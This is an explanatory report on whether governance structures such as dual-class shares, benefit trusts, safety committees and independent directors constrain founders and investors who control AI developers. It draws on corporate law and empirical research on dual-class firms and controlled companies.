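# Whether governance changes constrain AI companies when founders and investors keep control

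## Who controls a company and what counts as constraining them

Corporate governance is the set of rules for who runs a company and who can replace those people or hold them to account. Several developers of advanced artificial intelligence have rewritten theirs in unusual ways. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit parent with a committee that can halt the release of a model. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has given a group of outside trustees the right to elect most of its directors. Technology companies have also set up safety committees and replaced directors or chief executives, often after a scandal or a falling-out. Yet in most of these companies a founder, a few co-founders or a large investor kept much of their power, and people disagree about whether the changes affect what the companies decide. The disagreement is largely about who can fire whom, so this section begins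 with company law.

### How power runs through a company

A company raises money by selling shares. An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on part of the company's value and one vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and other senior officers, who hire and manage everybody else. Anthropic pointed out in 2023, when explaining its own structure, that by default only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the legal pressure on directors comes from people with money in the company.

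In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, directors manage the company and shareholders do not, however large their stake. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) calls this rule "a cardinal precept". A founder with 60% of the votes therefore cannot use them to order the release of a product, but can replace the directors who refuse. Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a majority of the voting shares remove a director with or without cause. The main exception is a staggered board, whose members come up for election in different years and ordinarily can be removed by shareholders only for cause. Many founders are also chief executive, in which case the directors supervise the person who elects them.

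Directors owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of someone who looks after other people's property. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its company law, lists two: loyalty, which means acting for the company and its shareholders rather than oneself, and care, which means becoming properly informed before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, a judge defers to directors who acted loyally and carefully, even if their decision turned out badly. Courts therefore hold directors liable for enriching themselves far more readily than for taking large risks in good faith.

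An independent director is a board member who has no job at the company and no material business ties to it. A director can meet this definition even if one shareholder's votes put them on the board.

Companies can depart from these defaults through the charter, the founding document that a company files with the state (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation). A Delaware charter can move powers away from the board. It can let one class of stock elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. It can also give some directors more votes than others. Charters elsewhere do similar things. SpaceX, the rocket company that took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026, is a Texas corporation, and Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of its Class B shares can remove Elon Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk controls those shares. The board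 therefore cannot replace him as chief executive, although choosing the chief executive is normally a board's most important power.

Contracts can shift power too. An investor may negotiate a board seat or a veto over certain deals, and a supplier of money or computing power that the company depends on may get its way without any formal right. A controlling stakeholder is any person or group that can decide who runs a company or what it does, whether through votes, contracts or the company's dependence on their money.

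A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's commercial arm has been a PBC since October 2025. PBC status widens what directors may consider but does not change who chooses them. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that this status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public, who cannot sue over how directors balance these interests.

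### The arithmetic of votes

Founders of technology companies often keep control through dual-class shares, meaning two or more classes of stock with different votes per share. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of the equity, all of it in shares with *k* votes each, while everyone else holds shares with one vote. The founder has *ks* votes for every 1 − *s* in other hands, so

founder's share of the votes = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

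Setting the founder's share of the vote to one half gives *s* = 1/(*k* + 1). With one vote per share, the founder needs half the company's equity. With ten votes per share, the usual number, the founder needs one-eleventh, or about 9.1%. A founder who keeps slightly more than that can sell over 90% of the equity and still outvote everyone else combined.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, fits the formula closely. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), put chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's stake at 14% of the company's economic value. With *s* = 0.14 and *k* = 10, the formula gives him 1.4/2.26, or 62% of the votes. The 2026 version of the proposal, also from PRI, puts his actual share of the votes at more than 61%.

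SpaceX is a second example. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, lists about 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares in October 2026. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they have 53.3 billion of the 61.6 billion votes, or 87% of the votes on 39% of the shares. The voting wedge, which is the gap between a holder's share of the votes and share of the company's value, is about 47 percentage points for Class B as a whole. Musk does not own every Class B share. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4% of the votes after its stock market listing.

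Non-voting shares further reduce the stake a founder needs for control. If a fraction *n* of the equity is non-voting stock held by others, the founder needs only (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1) of the equity to reach half the votes. With *n* at one half and ten-vote shares, that is 4.5%. Alphabet, the parent of Google and of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has a class of non-voting stock. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) has Class A and Class B holders elect the directors together, without Class C holders. According to another shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52% of the votes.

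A charter can also set a shareholder's percentage of the votes directly instead of calculating it from the number of shares held. Through a company of their own, Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on the company's value.

The NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) defines a controlled company as one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the votes for electing directors. Such a company may skip several protections that other listed companies must offer. It does not need a majority of independent directors, according to the law firm Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), and it can opt out of the NYSE's rules on the committees that set pay and nominate directors, according to another firm, Perkins Coie. It must still have an independent audit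 committee, and its outside directors must meet regularly without management. SpaceX and Anthropic, both listed on Nasdaq, are controlled companies under that exchange's rules.

Delaware's statute defines control more broadly, but only for judging deals in which a controller has a personal interest. It counts someone as a controlling stockholder if they hold a majority of the votes, have the right to pick a majority of the board, or hold at least a third of the votes along with managerial authority, provided that combination gives them power equivalent to a majority holder's. Someone whose shares carry ten votes each can hold a third of the votes with under 5% of the equity. Under this definition, Anthropic seems to have two controlling stockholders, since its founders hold most of the general votes and its trustees elect most of the board.

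### When a change counts as a constraint

A governance change constrains a company's controller if it leads to a different decision from the one the controller would have made without it. A new committee, a new charter clause or even a very public resignation does not count as a constraint until it changes a decision. The new decision does not have to be better, so a board that pushes a cautious founder into a hasty launch has also constrained that founder.

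We can observe the decision a company makes with its board in place, but not the one it would have made without that board. Suppose the executives at two companies each draw up twenty plans in a year. The first board never objects to anything and approves them all. The second would reject five, but the executives know its views and rewrite those five before the meeting, so it approves all twenty too. The minutes look the same, even though the second board changed a quarter of its company's plans. The record would also look the same if the directors sincerely agreed with the founder, perhaps because the founder picked people who would.

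Visible vetoes, on the other hand, can make a board seem more powerful than it is. A founder who blames the board for cancelling a product may have been about to cancel it anyway, under pressure from customers or a regulator. If the board blocks a release in March, and the founder then replaces two directors and releases the product in June, the board has constrained little besides the timing.

The better evidence of constraint comes from cases where the controller's preference is on record before the board acts, such as in court exhibits or a public dispute, and from comparisons of many companies before and after a governance change. There is little of either for AI developers. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies don't have to publish very much. Stokel-Walker (2026),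 in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, also distinguishes having a legal right to intervene from using it, and the public record contains much more about the rights than about their use.

### Four questions about any oversight body

When outsiders can't see the decisions, the design of the board, committee or trust meant to constrain the company still offers clues. Asking four questions exposes most of the weak points.

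1. Who appoints and removes its members? A director who can lose the seat for one unwelcome vote has a reason not to cast it. The question also applies one level up. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, but somebody had to choose the trustees: the company's board picked the first group, and the 2023 design left later choices to the trustees themselves.

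2. Who can amend its powers? The power to change or abolish the rules that create a governance body is an amendment right, and whoever holds it can outlast the body's objections. A Delaware board can set up a committee by resolution and lend it nearly all the board's own authority over the business. Unless the charter or bylaws protect the committee, a later resolution can take that authority back. Powers in a charter are harder to remove, though rarely impossible. Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's newer rules as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

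3. What information does it get? Most directors have other jobs and learn about the company from the executives they oversee. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report to them. That is a sensible rule for people who cannot check everything, but it does nothing to bring a matter to the board in the first place. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

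4. Who can enforce its decisions? OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has explicit authority to halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, under a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general. An order like that still needs staff who will carry it out, and someone with the right to go to court if they do not. Formal authority can also fail after a board has used it. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023; four days later he was on his way back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

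### Formal control at five AI developers

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Company | Who holds formal control | Means of control | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Appoints and removes every director of the commercial company; owns 26% of its equity | Stokel-Walker |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders | The Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other three seats | Anthropic; Stokel-Walker |
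| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | More than 61% of the votes | PRI |
| SpaceX/xAI | Elon Musk | About 82.4% of the votes at listing; his Class B shares elect a majority of the board | SpaceX |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | 52% of the votes, through ten-vote Class B shares | PRI |

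## What unequal voting rights do to company decisions

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, when all others carry one, can outvote every other shareholder combined while owning less than a tenth of the company. Economists and legal scholars have studied for decades how founders use that power, mostly at companies outside AI. They still disagree about whether it leaves other shareholders worse off.

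### Why a small stake changes incentives

A controller who owns a fraction *s* of the equity pays a fraction *s* of whatever a decision costs the company. Some of the gains, though, may go to the controller alone, such as higher pay, a bigger business to run or the pleasure of a favourite project. Economists call these private benefits of control. If a decision costs the company *C* and gives the controller a private benefit worth *B*, the controller comes out ahead whenever

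*B* > *sC*, which is the same as *C* < *B*/*s*

Suppose a decision gives the founder a private benefit worth $10 million. A selfish founder with half the equity would accept a company loss of up to $20 million, because they bear only half of it. With 14% of the equity, roughly Mark Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, the limit is $71 million, and with 5% it is $200 million.

In a company with one vote per share, a founder who wasted $200 million this way might soon be replaced. The other shareholders could elect new directors, or a rival could buy a majority of the shares and install its own managers. A founder with most of the votes can block both, and the wasteful decision is attractive to a founder with a small stake because other shareholders bear most of the loss.

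The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel wrote about founders in this position in their 2019 article *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a research survey by Adams and Ferreira (2026), cites a newer paper in which Bebchuk and Kastiel warn that the danger will grow as legal limits on controllers loosen.

### Votes, ownership and company value

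*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) presented the first comprehensive list of US dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders (officers and directors) held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. The paper measured value by Tobin's q, which compares what investors think a company is worth with the value of its assets. Companies had a higher q when insiders owned more of the equity and a lower q when insiders held more of the votes, as the formula would predict.

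Because companies choose their own share structures, a difference in value between dual-class and single-class companies could come from the founders' plans rather than from the unequal votes. A founder who plans to draw large private benefits has more reason to want extra votes, and so does one who expects investors to misunderstand a good idea.

Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for this by using features of each company at listing that predicted dual-class shares but, they hoped, were otherwise unrelated to its later value, such as whether it was named after a person. After this correction, the effect of votes lost almost all its statistical significance, while the effect of ownership mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt that the correction works, because a person's name often means that a founder or family is still involved, and other research links founders and families directly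 to value.

The finding about ownership is therefore better supported than the finding about voting. Two founders who each hold 60% of the votes may behave quite differently if one owns 40% of the company and the other owns 5%.

### Takeovers, pay and spending

Company value reflects a controller's decisions only indirectly. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) examined particular decisions, using the same list of companies. It divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the equity, so that a ratio of 2 means twice as much voting power as ownership, and compared companies with higher and lower ratios from 1995 to 2003. The table shows the differences associated with a ratio one standard deviation higher (roughly two points in the largest sample), after adjusting for factors such as company size and debt.

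| Decision | Sample | Difference with a higher ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding cash | 503 companies | An extra dollar of cash added 8 cents less to shareholder value |
| Chief executive's pay | 150 companies | $1.05 million more a year, against an average of $3.54 million |
| Buying other companies | 410 purchases by 189 companies | The buyer's share return around the announcement was 1.04 percentage points lower |
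| Large increases in capital spending | 427 companies | An extra dollar of spending added 27 cents less to shareholder value |

The pay, takeover and spending results are well within the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, while the cash result just misses it. All four effects were larger at companies where insiders held at least half the votes.

Masulis and colleagues also checked whether companies abandoned takeovers that investors disliked. For the quarter of deals with the worst share-price reaction, they estimated that the buyer had a 9.3% chance of withdrawing when insiders' share of the votes was closest to their share of the equity, and a 0.6% chance when the gap was widest. This is about the closest the research comes to measuring constraint, because it shows how often controllers changed course after investors objected publicly. The estimates rest on few cases, since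 buyers withdrew from only 24 of the 434 deals in the sample.

The ratio hardly moved within a company from year to year, so these are mostly comparisons between different companies. The authors think it unlikely that managers adjusted their holdings in advance of bad decisions, but they concede that some unmeasured trait could explain both the voting structure and the decisions. Adams and Ferreira also point out that a ratio rises both when insiders gain votes and when they sell equity, so the findings could reflect small equity stakes more than large voting power, as with company value.

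### Whether founders become harder to replace

Chief executives should stay in the job longer if extra votes protect them. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) studied 2,622 listings from the 1990s and found that dual-class companies changed chief executives slightly less often and were less likely to do so when profits were poor.

The results differ for newer listings. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), whose work Adams and Ferreira review, matched each of 79 dual-class companies with two similar single-class ones. Chief executives lasted a median of 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class ones. Takeovers explained the whole gap, since buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and only 16% of the dual-class ones. In an average year, 7.0% of dual-class chief executives resigned or were removed without a takeover, compared with 7.6% of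 single-class ones. Poor performance led to departures about as often in both groups. In their own larger sample, Adams and Ferreira found no meaningful difference in how long chief executives stayed.

This counts against the idea that dual-class shares generally keep bad managers in office, but it is less informative about a founder like Zuckerberg. Field and Lowry found that the chief executive held under a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of dual-class companies that listed from 1988 to 2017. The extra votes often belonged to a parent company, which could fire the chief executive as easily as any other majority owner. A founder can also give up the title and keep the votes, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin did at Google's parent company, so counting chief executives' departures doesn't show whether founders still have control.

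### The case for protecting founders

Defenders of dual-class shares say that founders know things investors don't. A project may look wasteful for years before it pays off, and investors who can replace the founder may cancel it too early. Some theorists argue that even a board loyal to shareholders should sometimes let a strong-minded chief executive pursue a plan the board thinks is mistaken, because overruling the executive destroys their motivation.

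*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) gives a version of the argument in which private benefits do some good. A founder puts years of work into a company, and much of that work has no value anywhere else. Shareholders could then dismiss the founder and keep the results. A founder who expects this will work less hard from the start. Dual-class shares remove the threat, and the private benefits that come with secure control become part of the founder's reward.

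In one model, the founder diverts a share of the company's earnings that starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling the longer the founder stays. Suppose a secure founder's extra effort raises annual earnings from 100 to 120. While the founder diverts 5%, shareholders receive 114, more than the 100 they would have received with an insecure founder. Once the founder diverts more than a sixth, they receive less than 100. Share prices reflect expectations about those later years, so the dual-class company's stock market advantage disappears before shareholders' annual earnings fall below 100.

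*The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) compares 563 dual-class companies from US listings between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies of similar size, profitability and industry. At the end of the listing year, the average Tobin's q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for their pairs, a premium of about 14%. After further adjustments, the dual-class companies had a higher q through year six, but from year seven their q was about 0.2 lower.

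Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the initial premium. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' voting power and their equity had widened, usually because insiders sold shares and kept their votes. Over eight years, insiders' average share of the equity fell from 44% to 34%. Founders can now separate votes from equity much further. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), Anthropic's Class F share lets each co-founder keep a say in the controlling vote after giving away 98% of their shares.

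Matching similar companies doesn't account for the founders' reasons for choosing the structure. Kim and colleagues instead followed companies that changed structure between 1971 and 2022. They compared 186 companies that introduced dual-class shares with companies that kept a single class, and the two groups had followed similar trends before the change. Tobin's q then rose by 0.21 at the companies that switched and stayed higher for about five years, but nearly all of the gain was gone by year ten. Citations to their patents, a rough measure of the founder's effort, rose and stayed higher. At 224 companies that merged their share classes into one, value dipped and then recovered, but patent citations fell permanently.

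This is the best evidence that founder control can help a company innovate, but companies chose when to switch to dual-class shares. A founder with a promising new project might ask for more votes just before starting it, and the project would have produced patents even without them. Kim and colleagues reply that if the choice of structure explained the pattern, their model would predict less effort and smaller private benefits at dual-class companies, and they find the opposite. Their reply depends on the model being right.

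A second test depends less on it. Until 1986 the New York Stock Exchange barred its companies from introducing dual-class shares, while two other US exchanges allowed it. Value rose by about 0.28 at 22 companies on the other exchanges that switched to dual-class shares, compared with similar New York companies that could not. The sample is small, and the 22 companies still chose to switch.

The same paper contains evidence for the critics. When sales were weak, older dual-class companies adjusted their investment to their opportunities less than older single-class companies did. Younger companies showed no such difference. One would expect this pattern if founders had grown attached to what they had built and nobody could make them cut it.

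### Putting a time limit on control

If founder control helps a young company but harms an old one, one obvious remedy is to let it expire. A sunset clause in the company's charter converts high-vote shares into ordinary ones after a set period or an event such as the founder selling shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel argued for time limits in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), and Cremers and colleagues think their results support limits of seven years or longer.

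Founders rarely give up their extra votes voluntarily. About 18% of the dual-class companies in the Cremers sample merged their share classes within nine years of listing. In a 2019 version of the 2026 paper, Kim and Michaely found that around two-thirds of dual-class companies had some kind of sunset clause. But most clauses depended on the founder selling or transferring shares, which the founder could avoid doing. Kim and Michaely preferred triggers that a controller can't manipulate, such as the company's age or a regular vote by the holders of low-vote shares.

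With Levit as a third author, they are now more doubtful, because a founder who knows that control will end in year ten has less reason to begin work that pays off in year fifteen. Kim and colleagues found that merging the share classes lowered value at companies without a sunset clause and had no visible effect at companies with one. They take this to mean that the clause had already weakened the founder's motivation. A simpler explanation is that investors, knowing the votes would expire, may have priced in the change years earlier.

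Lauterbach and Pajuste found that voluntary mergers of share classes raised Tobin's q on average, although some controllers seem to have used the excitement to sell their own shares at inflated prices. This does not show what a compulsory limit would do, because founders who volunteer to give up their extra votes probably differ from those forced to.

Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares by law in 1934. Four years earlier, companies with unequal votes had made up half the value of the Belgian stock market. Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) found that share prices rose at companies that had introduced the structure later and fell slightly at those that had it from the start. Adams and Ferreira welcome the test but caution that the study's statistics don't fully allow for a law moving many share prices at once.

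### What investors have earned

Dual-class shares have become common at US technology companies. According to Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025 had them, as did 37 of the 90 companies that listed overall. From 1980 to 2025, the figure was about one in ten.

Investors in dual-class technology companies have done well on average. Ritter calculated returns for the three years after listing for companies that went public between 1980 and 2024. The 309 dual-class technology companies beat companies of similar size and valuation by 18.6 percentage points, while the 3,025 single-class technology companies trailed theirs by 2.4 points. Outside technology, dual-class and single-class companies performed about equally badly.

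Differences in when the companies went public could explain part of the gap. In Ritter's yearly counts, nearly half of the dual-class technology companies went public in 2015 or later, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. About a fifth of the single-class companies went public in 1999 or 2000, around the peak of the dot-com bubble, compared with 13% of the dual-class companies. Matching companies on size and valuation may not fully remove the effect of swings in technology share prices over those decades.

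MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) finds a much less favorable result in a sample of 63 US companies that each raised at least $1 billion when they listed between 2011 and 2021. The median company whose controller had a larger share of the votes than of the equity trailed the US market by 22.4 percentage points a year up to the end of 2025, compared with 16 points for single-class companies. Shares fell by over 70% from their peak at 79% of the unequal-vote companies for which MSCI had full price data, compared with 50% of the others.

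Both results can be right because Ritter reports averages, which a few enormous successes can raise, while MSCI reports medians, which those successes barely affect. Founder control may produce more big successes and more big failures, but 60 large companies are too few to show it.

Returns are also a poor guide to how well founders make decisions. If investors expect a founder to waste money, they pay less for the shares at the start and then earn a normal return. Success may also lead to dual-class shares, because a founder can insist on better terms when many investors want to buy into the company. In a 2022 study of nearly 6,000 listings, Aggarwal and colleagues found that founders were more likely to keep control when private funding was plentiful and they needed the stock market less.

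### When the harm falls outside the company

These results all concern effects on shareholders, whereas AI safety is largely about harm to people who own no shares. The formula's *C* excludes that harm unless a court, a regulator or angry customers make the company pay for it. A company run entirely for its shareholders could therefore still take risks that are bad for everyone else. Patents and Tobin's q don't measure whether a company's products are safe, and faster innovation might make an AI developer more dangerous.

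Freedom from investor control could make a founder more careful. Suppose that delaying a model for safety testing would cost the company $1 billion. A founder who owns 2% bears $20 million of that, so even moderate concern for the public could justify the delay. Shareholders who care only about returns would bear the other $980 million and would want the model released without delay. In this case, the founder's wish to avoid harm is the private benefit *B*. Kim and colleagues similarly think dual-class shares make particular sense for founders with "altruistic preferences".

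A founder who wants to be first can also take risks that fall mostly on other shareholders. If rushing a release exposes the company to $1 billion in expected lawsuit costs, a founder with a 2% stake bears only $20 million, and worried investors can't outvote the founder to stop it. A founder with a small stake and firm control can give more weight to whatever he or she cares about, whether safety, fame or beating a rival.

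Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) studied 142 established US companies that introduced dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998, many of them controlled by founding families. At companies where insiders then sold at least 2% of the equity, investment rose, and earnings went from unusually steady to about as volatile as is typical for the industry. Controllers seem to have become more willing to take risks once they had less of their own wealth at stake. Profitability also rose, so shareholders may have benefited, but people outside an AI company could be exposed to its risks without sharing in the profits.

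Controllers whose votes far exceeded their equity seldom abandoned takeovers when investors objected. This is the finding most likely to apply to AI developers, and there is little reason to expect controllers to be more responsive to objections about safety. Whether that makes the public safer depends on whether the founder or the investors are more cautious, which studies of share prices can't show. Adams and Ferreira list the effect of founders' power beyond the firm among the questions that research has yet to address.

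## Independent directors under a controlling shareholder

Directors are better placed than investors to object to a controller's plan, since they hear about it before the company announces it and can vote it down. Company law therefore relies on independent directors to restrain controllers, even though controllers usually elect them.

Google used independent directors this way in 2012, when it wanted to issue non-voting shares to raise money without weakening its founders' control. A special committee of independent directors negotiated and approved the terms. Shareholders sued, and under the settlement the company could not relax an agreement restricting the founders' share transfers unless a committee of at least two independent directors approved. Bebchuk and Hamdani use the case in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017) to ask how much such approval is worth when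 the founders decide who sits on the board.

### Why directors side with the person who elects them

They argue that nobody can join the board of a controlled company, or stay on it after a first term, without the controller's support. Other shareholders can't elect a director to protect them or remove one who fails to. Directors therefore risk losing their seats if they resist the controller and risk very little if they go along. Many will also feel some gratitude to the person who chose them.

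A controlling shareholder can influence independent directors without threatening them. In a Delaware case about the fruit company Dole, the court described threats the controlling shareholder had made against a director who opposed his deal. A controller with good lawyers would give some other reason for the director's departure, or not renominate the director when the term ended.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, US stock exchanges required companies without a controlling shareholder to have independent directors choose board candidates, partly because chief executives had too much influence over who would supervise them. The exchanges exempt controlled companies from this requirement, even though, as Bebchuk and Hamdani point out, a controlling shareholder has far more power over the choice of directors than those chief executives had.

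Many directors take their legal duties seriously, and some stand up to controllers. But a stock exchange can check a director's business ties much more easily than the director's willingness to disagree. Strampelli (2018) describes this gap as the difference between independence in appearance and independence in mind.

Directors might resist a controlling shareholder to protect their reputations, because a director who approves bad deals could lose seats at other companies. The evidence is mixed. *Beyond Beholden* (Lin 2019) cites research in which directors who opted out of state laws protecting managers from takeovers later received more board seats. In other studies, directors of companies that had manipulated the dates of executives' stock options were no less successful than other directors at finding new seats. A reputation for toughness also does little to help a director win a seat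 from a controller who wants a quiet board.

Bebchuk and Hamdani limit their argument to conflicted decisions, in which the controller's interests diverge sharply from those of other shareholders. Examples are the controller's pay and a sale of the controller's property to the company. They want controllers to remain free to set business strategy. Releasing an AI model before its safety tests are complete would ordinarily count as strategy, so even the stronger directors they propose would have no special say in it.

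### Rewards for cooperative directors

A controller can also reward directors. Lin studied 88 freezeouts of Delaware companies announced between 2000 and 2014. In a freezeout, the controlling shareholder buys out all the other shareholders, and so benefits from a lower price. Each company had set up a committee of independent directors to assess the offer. Lin traced the careers of the 222 directors on these committees to see whether they got board seats or executive jobs at other companies under the same controller.

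Of 77 controlling shareholders who had negotiated deals with independent directors, 36% had appointed at least one of those directors to a position at another of their companies. Of the directors, 20% had worked for at least two of the same controller's companies. Many of them had no connection to the controller when they negotiated the deal and got the second position afterwards. When the investor Ronald Perelman bought out the other shareholders of M&F Worldwide, a committee of four independent directors negotiated with him. Less than a year after the deal closed, two of them, including the chairman, had joined the boards of other Perelman companies.

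Among people and families who controlled more than one listed company, 54.8% had repeat relationships with their independent directors, compared with 4.5% of those who controlled only one. Individuals had them more often (48.3%) than family groups (25%) or companies with dispersed shareholders (30.4%), perhaps because an individual can give someone a job without consulting anyone. By these measures, Elon Musk has more to offer a cooperative director than Mark Zuckerberg, because Musk runs several large companies and Zuckerberg's power is concentrated in one.

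Lin's figures probably understate the rewards, because databases seldom record jobs at private companies or investments in a director's fund. The figures also don't show that the directors accepted worse prices, since a controller might rehire someone simply because they were competent. Lin's results on reappointment don't establish whether the directors who got second jobs had negotiated less well than those who didn't, which one would need to know to separate the two explanations.

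### Evidence that independence can still help

If directors always deferred to the controlling shareholder, adding independent ones would make no difference. Dahya, Dimitrov and McConnell (2008), in *Dominant shareholders, corporate boards, and corporate value*, tested this using 2002 ownership and board data from 799 companies in 22 countries. Each company had a dominant shareholder with at least 10% of the votes. They counted directors as independent only if they had no visible tie to that shareholder, such as a shared surname or a job at one of the shareholder's other companies.

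Companies with more independent boards were worth more. Average Tobin's q was 1.57 where at least two-thirds of the directors were independent and 1.32 where no more than a third were. After adjustments for size, growth, industry and other factors, an increase in the independent share of the board from 30% to 60% was associated with a q about 0.13 higher.

The study also looked at deals between a company and its dominant shareholder, or other businesses tied to that shareholder. Controllers can use these deals to move money from a company in which they own a small stake to one in which they own a larger stake. Of the 754 companies whose filings the researchers found, 148 reported at least one such deal in 2002. When the independent share of the board was twice as large, the odds of a deal were about 30% lower. The frequency of these deals comes closer to measuring constraint than share values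 do, but the researchers could see only whether a deal had happened, not whether its terms were fair.

However, both results are hard to interpret because controllers choose their boards. Independent directors made up 56% of the board at companies that sold new shares between 2002 and 2004, compared with 50% at companies that did not. A controller who needs investors' money has a reason both to appoint independent directors and to behave well, so the directors might be a sign of the controller's good intentions rather than the cause of the good behavior. Dahya and colleagues used statistical corrections for this problem and still found a positive effect, but the corrections rely on measures of past share returns, which could themselves be related to company value.

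A Korean law provides a better test because it took the choice of board structure away from controllers. In 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, Korea ordered listed companies with assets above 2 trillion won (about $2 billion) to fill at least half their board seats with outside directors. These companies also had to set up an audit committee and a committee to nominate outside directors. Smaller companies had to fill only a quarter of their board seats with outside directors. *The effect of board structure on firm value* (Black and Kim, 2011) compared companies above and below the size threshold, before and after the government announced the reform.

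Shares of companies above the 1 trillion won threshold the government was then considering gained about 14 percentage points relative to those of mid-sized companies over the two main announcements of a size-based rule, in July and August 1999. By December, Tobin's q had risen about 14% more at companies above the final threshold than at mid-sized ones. For a typical company with a lot of debt, that would mean a 46% rise in the share price, which is so large that the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

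Black and Kim checked several other explanations. Large companies in six other East Asian economies had no similar gain, and large Korean companies did not suddenly become more profitable. The increase in value lasted until at least the end of 2004. Smaller companies that adopted the same reforms voluntarily also rose in value, by a predicted 11% or so.

The main lobby for Korea's family-controlled business groups opposed the law, so controllers seem to have expected to lose something from it. Investors paid more for the shares once the law looked likely to pass. Both reactions make sense if people thought the new boards would change controllers' decisions. But most of the price increase came before the new directors took office, so it reflects what investors expected the boards to do. Black and Kim also couldn't tell how much of the gain came from better management and how much from money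 that controllers would otherwise have taken.

Neither study clearly applies to US technology companies. Dahya and colleagues found the link between independence and value mainly in countries where the law protected shareholders poorly, including Korea. They found no clear link in the eight countries with the strongest protection, including the US. Rhee (2020) describes a Korean legal system that makes it hard for private parties to hold directors and controllers to account. Independent directors may add less where shareholders can already sue effectively. However, the US evidence is thin because the sample included only 16 US companies. Their dominant shareholders held 21% of the votes on average, a level at which they could lose a board election, unlike Zuckerberg, who holds more than 61%.

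### Letting other shareholders choose

Bebchuk and Hamdani propose making at least some directors accountable to the other shareholders. They divide control over directors into three decisions: first appointment, reappointment and removal before the end of a term. On each decision, the other shareholders can have no say, a veto or the sole power to decide, which makes 27 possible systems. If they had a veto over appointments, a controller with 60% of the votes would also need support from a majority of the remaining 40% to elect a director.

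The table shows how they classify five systems. The American Stock Exchange (AMEX) rule dates from 1976 and lapsed in the 1980s, and the UK rule is the one adopted in 2014.

| System | First appointment | Reappointment | Removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US default | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| UK | Both must agree | Both must agree | Controller |
| Israel | Both must agree | Other shareholders | Both must agree |
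| Italy | Other shareholders | New election | Controller |
| AMEX | Other shareholders | Other shareholders | Other shareholders |

In Italy, shareholders vote for competing lists of candidates, and at least one board seat goes to the most popular list with no ties to the controller. A shareholder needs at most 2.5% of the shares to submit a list. In Israel, companies must have at least two outside directors, who serve three-year terms. Shareholders other than the controller can block a first appointment and, since a later amendment, can reappoint a director over the controller's objection. Both authors advised the Israeli government on these reforms, so they aren't neutral judges of the results.

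AMEX had the strongest version, under which companies with unequal voting rights could list if holders of the low-vote shares elected at least a quarter of the board. In 2012, more than two decades after the rule lapsed, 26 such companies still met it, including the New York Times Company.

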